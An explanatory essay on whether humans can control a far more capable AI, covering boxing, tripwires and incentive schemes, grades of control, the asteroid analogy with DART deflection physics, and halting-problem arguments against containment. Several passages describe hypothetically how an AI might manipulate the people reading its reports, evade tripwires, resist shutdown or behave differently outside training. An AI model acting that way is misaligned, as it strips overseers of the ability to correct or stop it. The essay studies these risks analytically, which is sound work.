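# Can humans control an AI far more capable than themselves? The asteroid comparison and the arguments on both sides

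## What would it mean to control a far more capable AI?

The AI control problem is how to keep an artificial intelligence under human direction once it is more capable than the people directing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it at length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), and researchers still disagree about whether it can be solved. Some critics hold that nobody could control such a system, and they compare plans for doing so to steering an asteroid. Others reply that AI becomes more capable in steps, that people can study and correct each step, and that weaker parties often keep stronger ones in check. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of "control", which can mean having a working off switch or getting the results one wanted, and of "impossible", which can refer to a theorem or only to a shortage of time.

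### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* here means an AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses Bostrom's phrase, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), adds that tasks with no room for superior play, such as tic-tac-toe, do not count, and that a system can qualify without being as powerful as an AI could ever be. He thinks large companies and states mostly do not fit the description, because Microsoft in 2000, for example, would probably have done little better at Go against a champion than its best single player.

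The *capability gap* is how far an AI's abilities exceed those of the people or systems that oversee it. The gap depends on the overseer as well as the AI, so it may be much smaller for an overseer with better tools.

Suppose a drug company puts an AI in charge of its research. The AI chooses the experiments, divides the budget, orders materials and submits a plan each month for the managers to approve. In the first year the managers can follow the reasoning behind every plan. By the third year the plans depend on chemistry that nobody on the staff understands, and the managers approve them because the earlier ones worked.

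*Control* is the ability of humans to direct, correct or stop an AI, whether or not it shares their aims. Whether the managers still have it in the third year depends on how strictly the word is defined. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), describes the danger as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Managers who can retrain the AI or cut off its accounts keep at least part of that ability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets a higher standard, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Managers who cannot tell a plan for a better medicine from a plan that only looks like one do not meet that standard, even if they can reliably shut the AI down.

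*Alignment* means that an AI's aims fit what its developers or humanity want. "Aims" here means the outcomes that a system's choices steadily promote, and implies nothing about an inner life. Alignment and control can each exist without the other. The research AI might share the company's aims so closely that nobody needs to stop it, even though nobody could. Or it might have different aims and still do useful work because the managers have restricted what it can access.

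Writers also differ over what counts as losing control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes a "passive" form, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. The drug company is close to that by its third year. Carlsmith reserves "loss of control" for cases in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. He excludes voluntary handovers, though he adds that a handover makes any later misbehaviour more effective. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also focuses on power-seeking, on the grounds that it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

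*Oversight* means checking what an AI does and acting on what the check finds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something needs doing and have the causal influence to do it. The managers still have the influence but are losing the understanding. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU AI Act likewise requires that oversight include the ability to interpret a system's outputs and to override them. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can produce an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

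*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. If the managers order a corrigible research AI to abandon a project, it does so and hands over the records, even if it thinks the project should continue. An off switch alone does not make an AI corrigible, because a switch is of little use against a system that works to keep people from pressing it. Corrigibility also differs from full alignment, since an AI with somewhat mistaken aims could still let people correct them.

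### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

Bostrom treats the control problem as a special case of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ and who knows things the principal does not. John Danaher, in a summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of shareholders and company managers. Shareholders often pay managers partly in stock so both gain from the same results. An AI project has two such problems, an ordinary one between the sponsors and the engineers they hire, and an unusual one between the engineers and the AI.

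Bostrom divides the possible methods for controlling a superintelligent AI into two classes. *Capability control* limits what the AI can do, so that bad aims would cause less harm, while *motivation selection* shapes what it wants, so that its abilities are less dangerous. He thinks developers must have either kind in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too late to constrain it.

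The simplest form of capability control is boxing, which restricts the AI's contact with the world. The drug company could keep its AI off the internet and let it communicate only through typed reports, but a clever enough system might manipulate whoever reads them. A processor can also, in principle, send radio signals by moving charges around inside itself, so the builders might need a metal enclosure to block them. Another method, stunting, gives the AI slow hardware or little data. Too much stunting makes the AI just another unintelligent piece of software, but with too little it may work out what its makers tried to withhold. Tripwires shut the system down when a test detects an attempted escape, a suspicious new ability or a worrying change in its internal processing. Bostrom considers them useful in development but notes that an advanced AI might evade them and impatient developers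 might weaken them.

His incentive methods give the AI a reason to cooperate. In one version the AI values only secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time and will destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string gives it 99% of all the utility it could ever have, and each later string gives 99% of what remains. The next string is therefore always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones together. Suppose that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating less than 1%. By defecting, the AI then gives up expected utility roughly equal to the value of all the later strings, so it does better to cooperate unless it already expects to lose nearly all of them. The arithmetic is correct, but people administer the scheme, and an AI that doubts their honesty or their ability to keep it going might take drastic precautions to secure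 its supply.

Danaher covers the other class in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Direct specification programs rules into the AI, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and Danaher notes that a superintelligence that took this literally might put everyone into a coma. Domesticity gives the AI modest aims, such as answering questions correctly from within a confined setting, but even a correct answer might take vast resources to compute. Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought long and hard, but a slight error in the procedure could be disastrous. Augmentation raises the intelligence of a mind that already has acceptable motives, probably a human one, but this might magnify its flaws.

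Researchers disagree about how far capability control can be relied on. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that such methods are temporary at best. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, similarly warns that a boxed AI may fall behind an unboxed one built by somebody less careful. The guide adds that this may be too gloomy, since a restricted AI might do enough useful work to bring about a safer situation. Carlsmith also expects limits on an AI's options to play some part, even at the level of superintelligence. Corrigibility belongs on both sides of Bostrom's division, because it is a feature of the AI's motives that serves to keep external controls working.

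### Four grades of control

A person can also have more or less control over an AI. Yampolskiy distinguishes four levels of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" The table compares his example with the research AI, whose managers have told it to stop a drug trial.

| Grade | The car | The research AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Halts all doses that day, including for patients whom sudden withdrawal would harm |
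| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Takes the patients off the drug safely, then ends the trial |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | Infers that one side effect worries the managers and stops only the doses that cause it |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because exercise would do the passenger good | Ended the trial last week and began one that it judges better |

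Literal obedience gets riskier as the capability gap widens, because the managers become less able to foresee the results of their own orders. Each step away from literal obedience avoids some of those accidents but gives the machine more of the decision. At the delegated end, the outcome depends entirely on the AI's aims. Yampolskiy concludes that no grade provides both control and safety, as part of his broader argument that control is impossible. One might object that the grades leave out whether the passenger can overrule the car. Under the definition above, a car that heads for the rest stop is still under control if it pulls over when the passenger repeats the order, but not if it ignores the second order, even if it guessed right about the restroom.

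### What "feasible" can mean

Someone who says that control is feasible may mean only that it is *possible in principle*, in the sense that some design, with some set of arrangements around it, would work. Denying this is a very strong claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the problem, notes in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy that the denial covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

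A stronger claim is that control is *achievable with known methods*, so that a competent team could do it today. The evidence for this claim is much less encouraging. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls alignment an open scientific problem and the study of how to manage possibly misaligned systems a young field. That does not settle whether control is possible in principle. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argues that early failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it has no solution.

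Another question is whether control is *achievable in time under competition*. Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist, worries about deadlines and the lack of second attempts. He has said that he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work and no penalty for failing. Carlsmith distinguishes "fully competitive safety", which would let a careful developer keep pace with even the most reckless rival, from a weaker requirement that he considers enough. Under the weaker one, safety only has to be competitive enough to prevent a loss of control, given the competition that actually exists. The drug company example shows how control can be achievable in one sense but not another. Its managers may know a review procedure that would catch every dangerous plan but takes six weeks, while a rival that skips the review files its patents in two.

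The meaning of control also depends on how much safety it requires. A *permanent guarantee* rules out catastrophe forever, while an *acceptably low risk* makes it unlikely over a stated period. Ordinary engineering aims for acceptably low risk. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of absolute safety, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Yampolskiy thinks this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake, and writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" in such cases. He is right that risk accumulates. A constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century, so a yearly risk that seems tolerable may be intolerable if it never falls. Carlsmith nevertheless doesn't require a permanent guarantee. On his account, developers solve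 the alignment problem if they gain safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI agents, and they can then use those agents' help to deal with later dangers.

People who do not separate these senses of control can argue without actually disagreeing. Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, wondered whether enough thought had gone into simply cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. The writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem and said that people will change an AI's algorithms when they regret its decisions. Both remarks, which *Superintelligence 13* reproduces, describe methods that work on systems that do not resist. Kelly may be right about the machines of his day, but Bostrom was asking about a system that could anticipate a shutdown and mislead the people who would carry it out, and that question is still open.

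Yampolskiy's survey of optimists shows a confusion about standards. He quotes a writer named Baumann, who calls alignment "just an engineering challenge" and puts the probability of success, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of others. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has offered a proof. But by estimating 80%, Baumann already concedes that there is no guarantee, so the two could agree on every fact. They disagree about whether a one-in-five chance of failure is a reason for confidence or for alarm, and a proof about guarantees would not settle that.

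These problems may arise before an AI surpasses its overseers at everything, because AI abilities develop unevenly. Bengio and colleagues call this pattern "jagged". The leading systems they describe reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. A capability gap can therefore open in one part of a job long before it opens in the rest. The drug company's managers may become unable to check the chemistry while they still catch mistakes in the purchase orders, and catching those mistakes may lead them to believe wrongly that they are still checking all the work. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but that present decisions, including what access and permissions to give AI systems,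 would shape whether later ones do.

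## What does the asteroid comparison claim, and how far does it hold?

People compare advanced AI to an asteroid to make different points. In one version, the asteroid is already heading for Earth and humanity is neglecting the threat. In another, a company deliberately brings the asteroid to Earth and promises to land it safely, and the objection is to that plan. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue that humans cannot control a superintelligent AI needs something close to the second version, because plans for control concern a system that people build deliberately.

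### Neglecting an asteroid and steering one to Earth

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) used the example of an approaching asteroid to answer colleagues who thought superhuman AI too distant to worry about. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he thinks, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take.

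The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME, uses the asteroid comparison to argue that people are neglecting the risk from AI. If half of all astronomers gave an inbound asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, one would expect a mission to deflect it. He reports a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance, and says the main responses have been denial, mockery and resignation. He likens these responses to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan for deflecting an asteroid but lose out to celebrity gossip and lobbying. His headings are excuses in the style of the film, such as "There is no asteroid" and "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". In an interview for TIME's *Max Tegmark*, he again called the film an excellent picture of the situation,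 if the asteroid represents superintelligence.

The film's plan to deflect the asteroid would have worked, and Tegmark insists that there is still time to change course. By "deflecting" he mostly means keeping humanity away from an uncontrolled superintelligence, for instance by pausing the largest training runs, rather than steering one that already exists. He says that safety researchers, including himself, have so far failed to produce a trustworthy plan for making a superintelligence aligned or controllable, but this is a claim about known methods, and he does not argue that steering is impossible.

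Linch Zhang (2024) used the other version in an April Fools' Day announcement of a startup called Open Asteroid Impact. The company would redirect asteroids to Earth and mine them on the ground, because nobody has experience mining in zero gravity. It calls itself an asteroid mining *safety* company and says it must race ahead so that more dangerous companies don't get there first. In a commentary published a year later under the name Linch, Zhang explains that the joke was aimed at OpenAI and its competitors. The company's website advertises "precision microtargeting", which means landing on roughly the right continent. Zhang wanted that line to show that most alignment researchers fear gross failures that would kill people on a huge scale and have little to do with fine points of moral philosophy.

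### The comparison as an argument

The joke works without stated premises, but an argument against the feasibility of control needs them. A critic who compares control plans to steering an asteroid seems to have something like this in mind:

1. A superintelligent AI, like a large asteroid, would have far more power than anything people could use to steer it.
2. If they missed, the result would be irreversible.
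3. Nobody has ever steered such a thing before.
4. Therefore people cannot steer it.

The conclusion does not follow, because all of this would also have been true in 2021 of a plan to deflect a dangerous asteroid: the asteroid would have weighed millions of times more than any spacecraft, a failure would have been final, and nobody had ever deliberately changed the path of a celestial body. Yet the plan would have been physically sound. So the argument needs the further premise that no small push, made early enough and in the right direction, would work.

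It is much easier to defend the weaker conclusion that nobody should stake everyone's survival on steering the object without far better evidence that it will work. Most people who laugh at Zhang's company probably mean only this. But this is a judgement about acceptable risk, and someone who thinks control is possible in principle could agree with it.

### How a weak push moves a large asteroid

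The simplest way to deflect an asteroid is to hit it with a spacecraft. The collision changes the asteroid's speed only slightly, so the method depends on letting the effect accumulate over many trips around the Sun.

Take an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit, moving at speed v and taking a time T to go round once. A spacecraft hits it from behind and adds a small speed Δv. The extra energy puts the asteroid on a slightly larger orbit, whose size grows by the fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes, the period grows by one and a half times that fraction, or 3Δv/v. The asteroid therefore comes round late by 3TΔv/v on every lap. At speed v, this delay amounts to a distance of 3TΔv. Over a total time t the delays add up to

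shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × Δv × t

*Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles* (Koenig and Chyba, 2007) derives a general equation for elliptical orbits, which reduces to this one when the orbit is a circle. The push only has to change the asteroid's arrival time, so that Earth is not at the crossing point when the asteroid gets there.

Ten years is about 3.15 × 10^8 seconds, so a nudge of 1 cm/s ten years before the predicted impact shifts the asteroid by 3 × 0.01 × 3.15 × 10^8 metres, or roughly 9,500 km. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, but its gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. By Koenig and Chyba's estimate, this makes the planet's effective radius about 1.4 times larger, or some 8,900 km, so the nudge is just enough to prevent the impact. An asteroid near Earth's orbit travels at around 30 km/s, so the nudge changes its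 speed by one part in three million.

With one year's warning, the same nudge shifts the asteroid by only about 950 km, so the spacecraft would have to push ten times harder. Park and Mazanek, in *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*, also give about 1 cm/s as the nudge required a decade ahead. They add that although halving the time generally doubles the required nudge, it also rises and falls with the asteroid's position on its orbit. The simple formula is therefore only a rough guide over a single year.

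A heavier asteroid also needs a heavier or faster spacecraft for the same nudge. Koenig and Chyba simulated impacts on rocky bodies with the orbits of 795 catalogued asteroids, using only rockets of the kind then available. One impact five years ahead was enough to deflect every asteroid 250 metres across. For asteroids a kilometre across, ten impacts with 20 years' warning would deflect 94% of them, as would two impacts with a century's warning. ESA's *Mission Analysis* (2004) concludes that asteroids of that size essentially cannot be deflected, only destroyed. The conclusions differ at least partly because Koenig and Chyba allow for several launches and up to a hundred years. Even for asteroids, then, a claim that something cannot be steered may hold only for the time and equipment assumed.

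NASA tried the method on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. *Can a nonprofit help protect Earth from dangerous asteroids?* calls DART the first mission dedicated to testing a way of deflecting an asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos, which had taken about 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. Astronomers measured the change by timing the eclipses as the two bodies passed in front of each other. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) reports that the impact also altered the pair's path around the Sun. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) reports that it changed the rotation of Didymos, which the spacecraft had not touched.

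A weak force can therefore steer a far more powerful object. If the asteroid comparison rested only on the principle that it can't, the physics of asteroids would refute the comparison.

### One attempt, without practice

Planners could make several attempts to deflect an asteroid even if, as the critic could reply, the asteroid is large enough that failing would be irreversible. With ten planned attempts, engineers would have nine chances to measure the new orbit and adjust the next attempt, and only a miss on the last one would be fatal. AI developers have similar chances to make corrections while a system is still too weak to do irreversible harm. People disagree about the single-chance argument because they disagree about whether those corrections would still work on the first system strong enough to do such harm.

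Lack of experience is a more serious worry, as the asteroid case shows. Before DART, *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) listed the amount of rock the collision would throw off as a big unknown. This debris also pushes the asteroid, like exhaust from a rocket. In Koenig and Chyba's simulations, a model based on dry sand gave the debris between 5 and 17 times the momentum of the spacecraft. Another model gave 38.5 times, and they also ran a worst case with no debris. Theory alone left this wide range even though asteroids obey well-understood laws. NASA could narrow it by crashing DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid that follows the same laws as a dangerous one. It is much less clear that a weak AI is as good a stand-in for a superintelligent one.

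A lack of precedent does not show that something is safe, either. Zhang's website includes the reassurance that no asteroid redirected by humans has ever killed anyone. Russell had heard people make the same argument in earnest about machines, that they have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, never will. He listed it among arguments that hardly merit refutation. An untried thing has no record of success or failure, so the proper response is to be unsure, and it would be odd to treat the lack of precedent as decisive for only one side.

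### Which of the conditions does an AI meet?

People can deflect an asteroid because they can predict its path, know roughly what a push will do and have time to wait for the effect, and because the asteroid does nothing in response.

Doubling an asteroid's mass halves the change in velocity it gets from the same collision. An AI's power does not obstruct steering in quite the same way, because changing its objective or training data need not get harder when the system becomes better at chemistry. The drug company's managers, in the example of the research AI, could retrain it in the third year much as they did in the first. Their difficulty is knowing which change to make and telling afterwards whether it had the effect they wanted.

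That is a problem of prediction, and asteroids are far easier to predict. Koenig and Chyba expect that such orbits can be projected reliably one or two centuries ahead. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* reports that by March 2023 observers had reduced the uncertainty in the position of Didymos to about 50 metres. Nobody can forecast the behaviour of an advanced AI with anything like this accuracy. Some kinds of prediction may even become easier as an AI improves, without helping much with control. A spectator can be nearly certain that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, will win its next game, but stopping it would require predicting its moves, which the spectator can't do.

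Some asteroids are both hard to predict and easy to move. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Sarah Greenstreet, 2019) simulated 10,000 asteroids on course to hit Earth. Some needed as little as a twentieth of the push that most needed, because they would first pass close to a planet whose gravity would magnify any change in their path. *Threat Mitigation* estimates that an earlier close pass of Earth can change the required push by a factor of 100,000. But the same sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether such an asteroid will hit, and Lu notes that the easiest asteroids to deflect are the hardest to identify as threats. A badly aimed push could presumably turn a near miss into a hit. An AI in training may be more like these asteroids than like an ordinary one. Modest changes in training can alter its behaviour a good deal, but its developers may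 not know how it would have behaved without a change or how it will behave after one.

A small push can also stop being enough after a particular date. The asteroid Apophis will pass close to Earth in 2029, and astronomers once thought there was a small chance that it would return and hit in 2036. ESA calculated that shifting it by about one kilometre before the 2029 pass would prevent the impact, and that a 700 kg spacecraft launched as late as 2026 could do this. After the pass, deflecting it would be far harder. Later observations ruled out the 2036 impact, but the case illustrates a point often made by advocates of early safety work, that a correction may be easy before some threshold and nearly impossible afterwards.

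Nobody knows when AI will become superintelligent. Tegmark quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but by 2023 thought it might take 20 or less. Tegmark also cites a prediction market's forecast that superintelligence would probably follow less than a year later. If that is right, most of the time to prepare comes before anyone has a superintelligence to study.

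On the other hand, people decide whether and when to build a superintelligence, while an asteroid arrives on schedule unless someone deflects it. A guest on The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) made this point, arguing from history that technologies are not inevitable just because they promise profit and power. Developers who needed another ten years could in principle take them, but competition makes this difficult, and Tegmark himself writes that "No player can pause alone."

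### An object that people design, and that may resist

The most obvious difference between an AI and an asteroid is that people make the AI. Astronomers often do not know an asteroid's density, composition or internal structure, whereas an AI's developers choose its architecture, its data and the behaviour they reward. They can also copy it, put the copies through thousands of trials, discard the ones that do badly and start again from an earlier version. No planetary defence agency can do this with asteroids. Zhang's company would look much less foolish if it had made its asteroids in a laboratory, starting with pebbles, and tested each size before moving on to the next.

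This is a good objection to the comparison as it stands, but it does not show that control is feasible, because training is an indirect way to design a system. Developers reward behaviour and get a system that produces the rewarded behaviour in training but may behave differently elsewhere. Unlike an asteroid, an AI can also respond to attempts to steer it, which could make control harder. Russell argues that even a superintelligent machine with no wish to stay alive would act to prevent its own shutdown if it were pursuing some objective and knew it would fail if switched off.

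An asteroid with its own telescopes and engines could watch for approaching spacecraft and correct its course after each impact. The formula for the shift would then be useless. A long lead time would also lose much of its value, because the asteroid could use those years to prepare. So DART's success offers little reassurance about a superintelligence that opposes its overseers. If people can steer such an object at all, the best time is before its engines work, or during its construction, when they could try to build it without the tendency to correct its course.

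How strongly we should expect an AI to resist control depends on how it gets its aims. Russell's argument is about what he calls the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have given it. He thinks this model is bad engineering and that researchers should replace it. Although he uses the asteroid comparison, he has some hope of control, and describes the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable". Someone could accept that a machine with a fixed objective would resist control but deny that every superintelligence must have one.

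### Does the missing upside matter?

According to Zhang's commentary, Matthew Barnett wrote one of the jokes on Zhang's website and later criticised the whole analogy. In a comment under Zhang's announcement, he argues that asteroid mining has almost no upside. Minerals account for less than 1% of the value of the world's output, so cheap metal from space would probably not improve people's lives much. An AI that could substitute for researchers and other workers, however, might transform medicine and raise living standards by several orders of magnitude. He finds the satire misleading because it compares something with enormous potential for good and harm to something with potential mainly for harm.

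Another commenter replied that a good's small share of today's economy is a poor guide to what it would be worth if it became very cheap. If quinoa cost a thousand times less, people might burn it as fuel, and its share of the economy could grow enormously. Barnett agreed that such cases are conceivable but replied that minerals are poor substitutes for most other things, including food and labour. His argument seems the stronger one on minerals.

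His objection bears on whether the gamble is worth taking, not on whether the company can land the asteroid, which would hit just as hard whatever it was made of. A 1% risk of catastrophe would be absurd for cheaper nickel, but some people would at least consider it to cure most diseases. Russell makes a related reply to people who accuse critics of ignoring AI's benefits. He says that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, and that there will be no benefits if developers fail to deal with the risks. He points to nuclear power, where the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as in the years just before the Chernobyl disaster.

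### The rocket comparison

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, prefers to compare alignment to a Moon landing. Its essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, a copy of which is at the Future of Life Institute, separates three tasks: reaching escape velocity safely, choosing a landing site, and "rocket alignment", the technical work needed to reach the chosen destination. Critics often ask what exactly would go wrong with the rocket if nobody developed calculus, and whether, for example, the pilot would be unable to add up the tiny vectors fast enough. MIRI answers that its case for basic theory does not depend on picturing one specific failure.

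People build rockets, so the rocket comparison avoids one weakness of the asteroid comparison. The difficulty is also different, because the rocket's engines are strong enough to turn it but the engineers lack the theory that would tell them which way to point it. The comparison supports the claim that known methods are inadequate. If anything, it suggests that control is possible in principle, since people did reach the Moon. But a rocket does not resist its engineers, so this comparison, like the one with DART, leaves out the difficulty of controlling something that resists.

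Not everyone who fears the outcome likes the asteroid comparison. Zhang borrowed it for a joke on the website but, according to the commentary, did not find MIRI's use of it persuasive. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarises Quintin Pope's broader objections to Yudkowsky's comparisons. He thinks machine learning is unlike computer security, because a system in training does not face adversaries to the same extent. He considers raising a child an important analogue, and people do not raise children with a security engineer's mindset. But a child is born with a human brain, so parents can rely on a great deal that they did not have to instil.

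### What an analogy can establish

DART refutes the general principle that the weak can never steer the powerful, because one counterexample is enough. It does not prove that a weak force can steer anything given time.

An analogy can also expose a gap in reasoning. When the company in Zhang's analogy says that it must race to bring down asteroids before less careful companies do, readers see at once that this is not a sufficient reason. They can then ask what would make it sufficient for an AI company. One possible answer is that rivals are already building the technology and would not stop if one company did. Zhang seems to allow for this sort of reply. The commentary says that a similar argument, that one's own country ought to get there first, "might well check out, but you need more steps."

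The asteroid comparison can't establish a probability. Tegmark's 10% comes from a survey of AI researchers, and the comparison doesn't make that estimate any more or less reliable. Similarity in some respects also doesn't imply similarity in others. A superintelligence might resemble an asteroid in how much damage it could do, which is a reason to take it seriously, but respond differently to attempts to change its course.

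People also choose comparisons because they persuade. The forum post *Max Tegmark's new Time article* recommended Tegmark's essay to newcomers partly because Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who likens AI safety to aircraft safety, would find it hard to match. Aircraft became safe over decades as engineers studied crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, but nobody would be left to study the impact of a large enough asteroid. Deciding which comparison fits AI better requires already knowing whether its early failures will be small enough to learn from.

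## Does computability theory prove that control is impossible?

Unlike an analogy, a theorem might prove that control is impossible. In a 2016 preprint, published as a journal article in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argue from a result about the limits of computers that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI. Their central proof is sound, but it shows only that no single checking program can be right about every program, and control does not require such a checker.

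### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that searches for an even number that is also odd. It can be very hard to tell whether a program will finish. Suppose a program checks the odd numbers one after another and stops when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Mathematicians have looked for such a number for centuries without finding one or proving that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running the program would answer the question only if it stopped.

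The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists. If there were one, called H, someone could write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary then runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

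*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will ever have a sequel. If an author looks up the entry for his own book and then does the opposite, the catalogue is wrong.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* when, as here, no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. An algorithm may still answer it correctly for many inputs.

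### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm humans. A containment system could then run only the programs that the checker clears. They show that no such checker exists by turning it into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and input I, and suppose you want to know whether T halts on I.
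2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, with no contact with the outside world, and then does something that harms humans.
3. If T halts, the new program reaches its second stage and does harm. If T runs forever, the new program never gets there and harms nobody.
4. Give the new program to the harm-checker, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it does not.

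The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can do that, the checker cannot exist.

To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI must be able to simulate any other program, and that at least one operation available to it harms humans. Predicting the AI is then as hard as predicting programs in general, and they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

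The 2016 preprint concludes that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 article says this only of "total containment", and adds that the best anyone can hope for is an arbitrarily small error rate, never zero. This is a big concession, because someone who wants an acceptably low risk rather than a permanent guarantee could accept the whole theorem and keep working on containment.

### Rice's theorem

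The same argument works for many properties besides harmfulness. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that concerns what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The proof takes a property and assumes that a program that runs forever and produces nothing lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Let Q be a program that has the property, and let a combined program first run T on I and then behave exactly like Q. The combined program has the property if T halts and lacks it if T runs forever, so a perfect checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. The harm proof is essentially the case in which Q harms people.

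Alfonseca and colleagues point out that "displays superintelligence" is also a property of this kind, so no general test could tell us when superintelligence has arrived. But they state the theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property of a program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it covers what a program does, not how it is written. For example, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. This matters for safety because the way a program is written can guarantee something about what it does. A program that contains no command for opening a valve, and no means of acquiring one, will not open the valve.

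### No checker for every program, but checkers for many

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, argues mainly that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, and researchers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system.

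The proof also does not depend on intelligence. The program T can be short and simple. If the theorem showed that people cannot control a superintelligence, it would also show that they cannot control the software in a lift. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run ordinary software without formal guarantees, but doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but their reason is that such a system would be complex and adaptable, and the theorem does not address either property.

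Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the programs that write the most symbols before halting for their size, measured in internal states. When they wrote, the five-state record was unsettled because nobody had managed to prove that about 40 remaining candidates run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case, using separate arguments for the hardest programs. The general problem is still undecidable, and Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the difficulty grows without limit as programs get bigger. But the difficulty also depends on design, and a large program written to be checkable may be much easier to verify than a small one that nobody designed.

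The reply about particular programs needs some care because a superintelligence is assumed to be able to run any program. If one particular AI could do that and act on the results without restriction, no algorithm could determine for every input whether that AI would do harm. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

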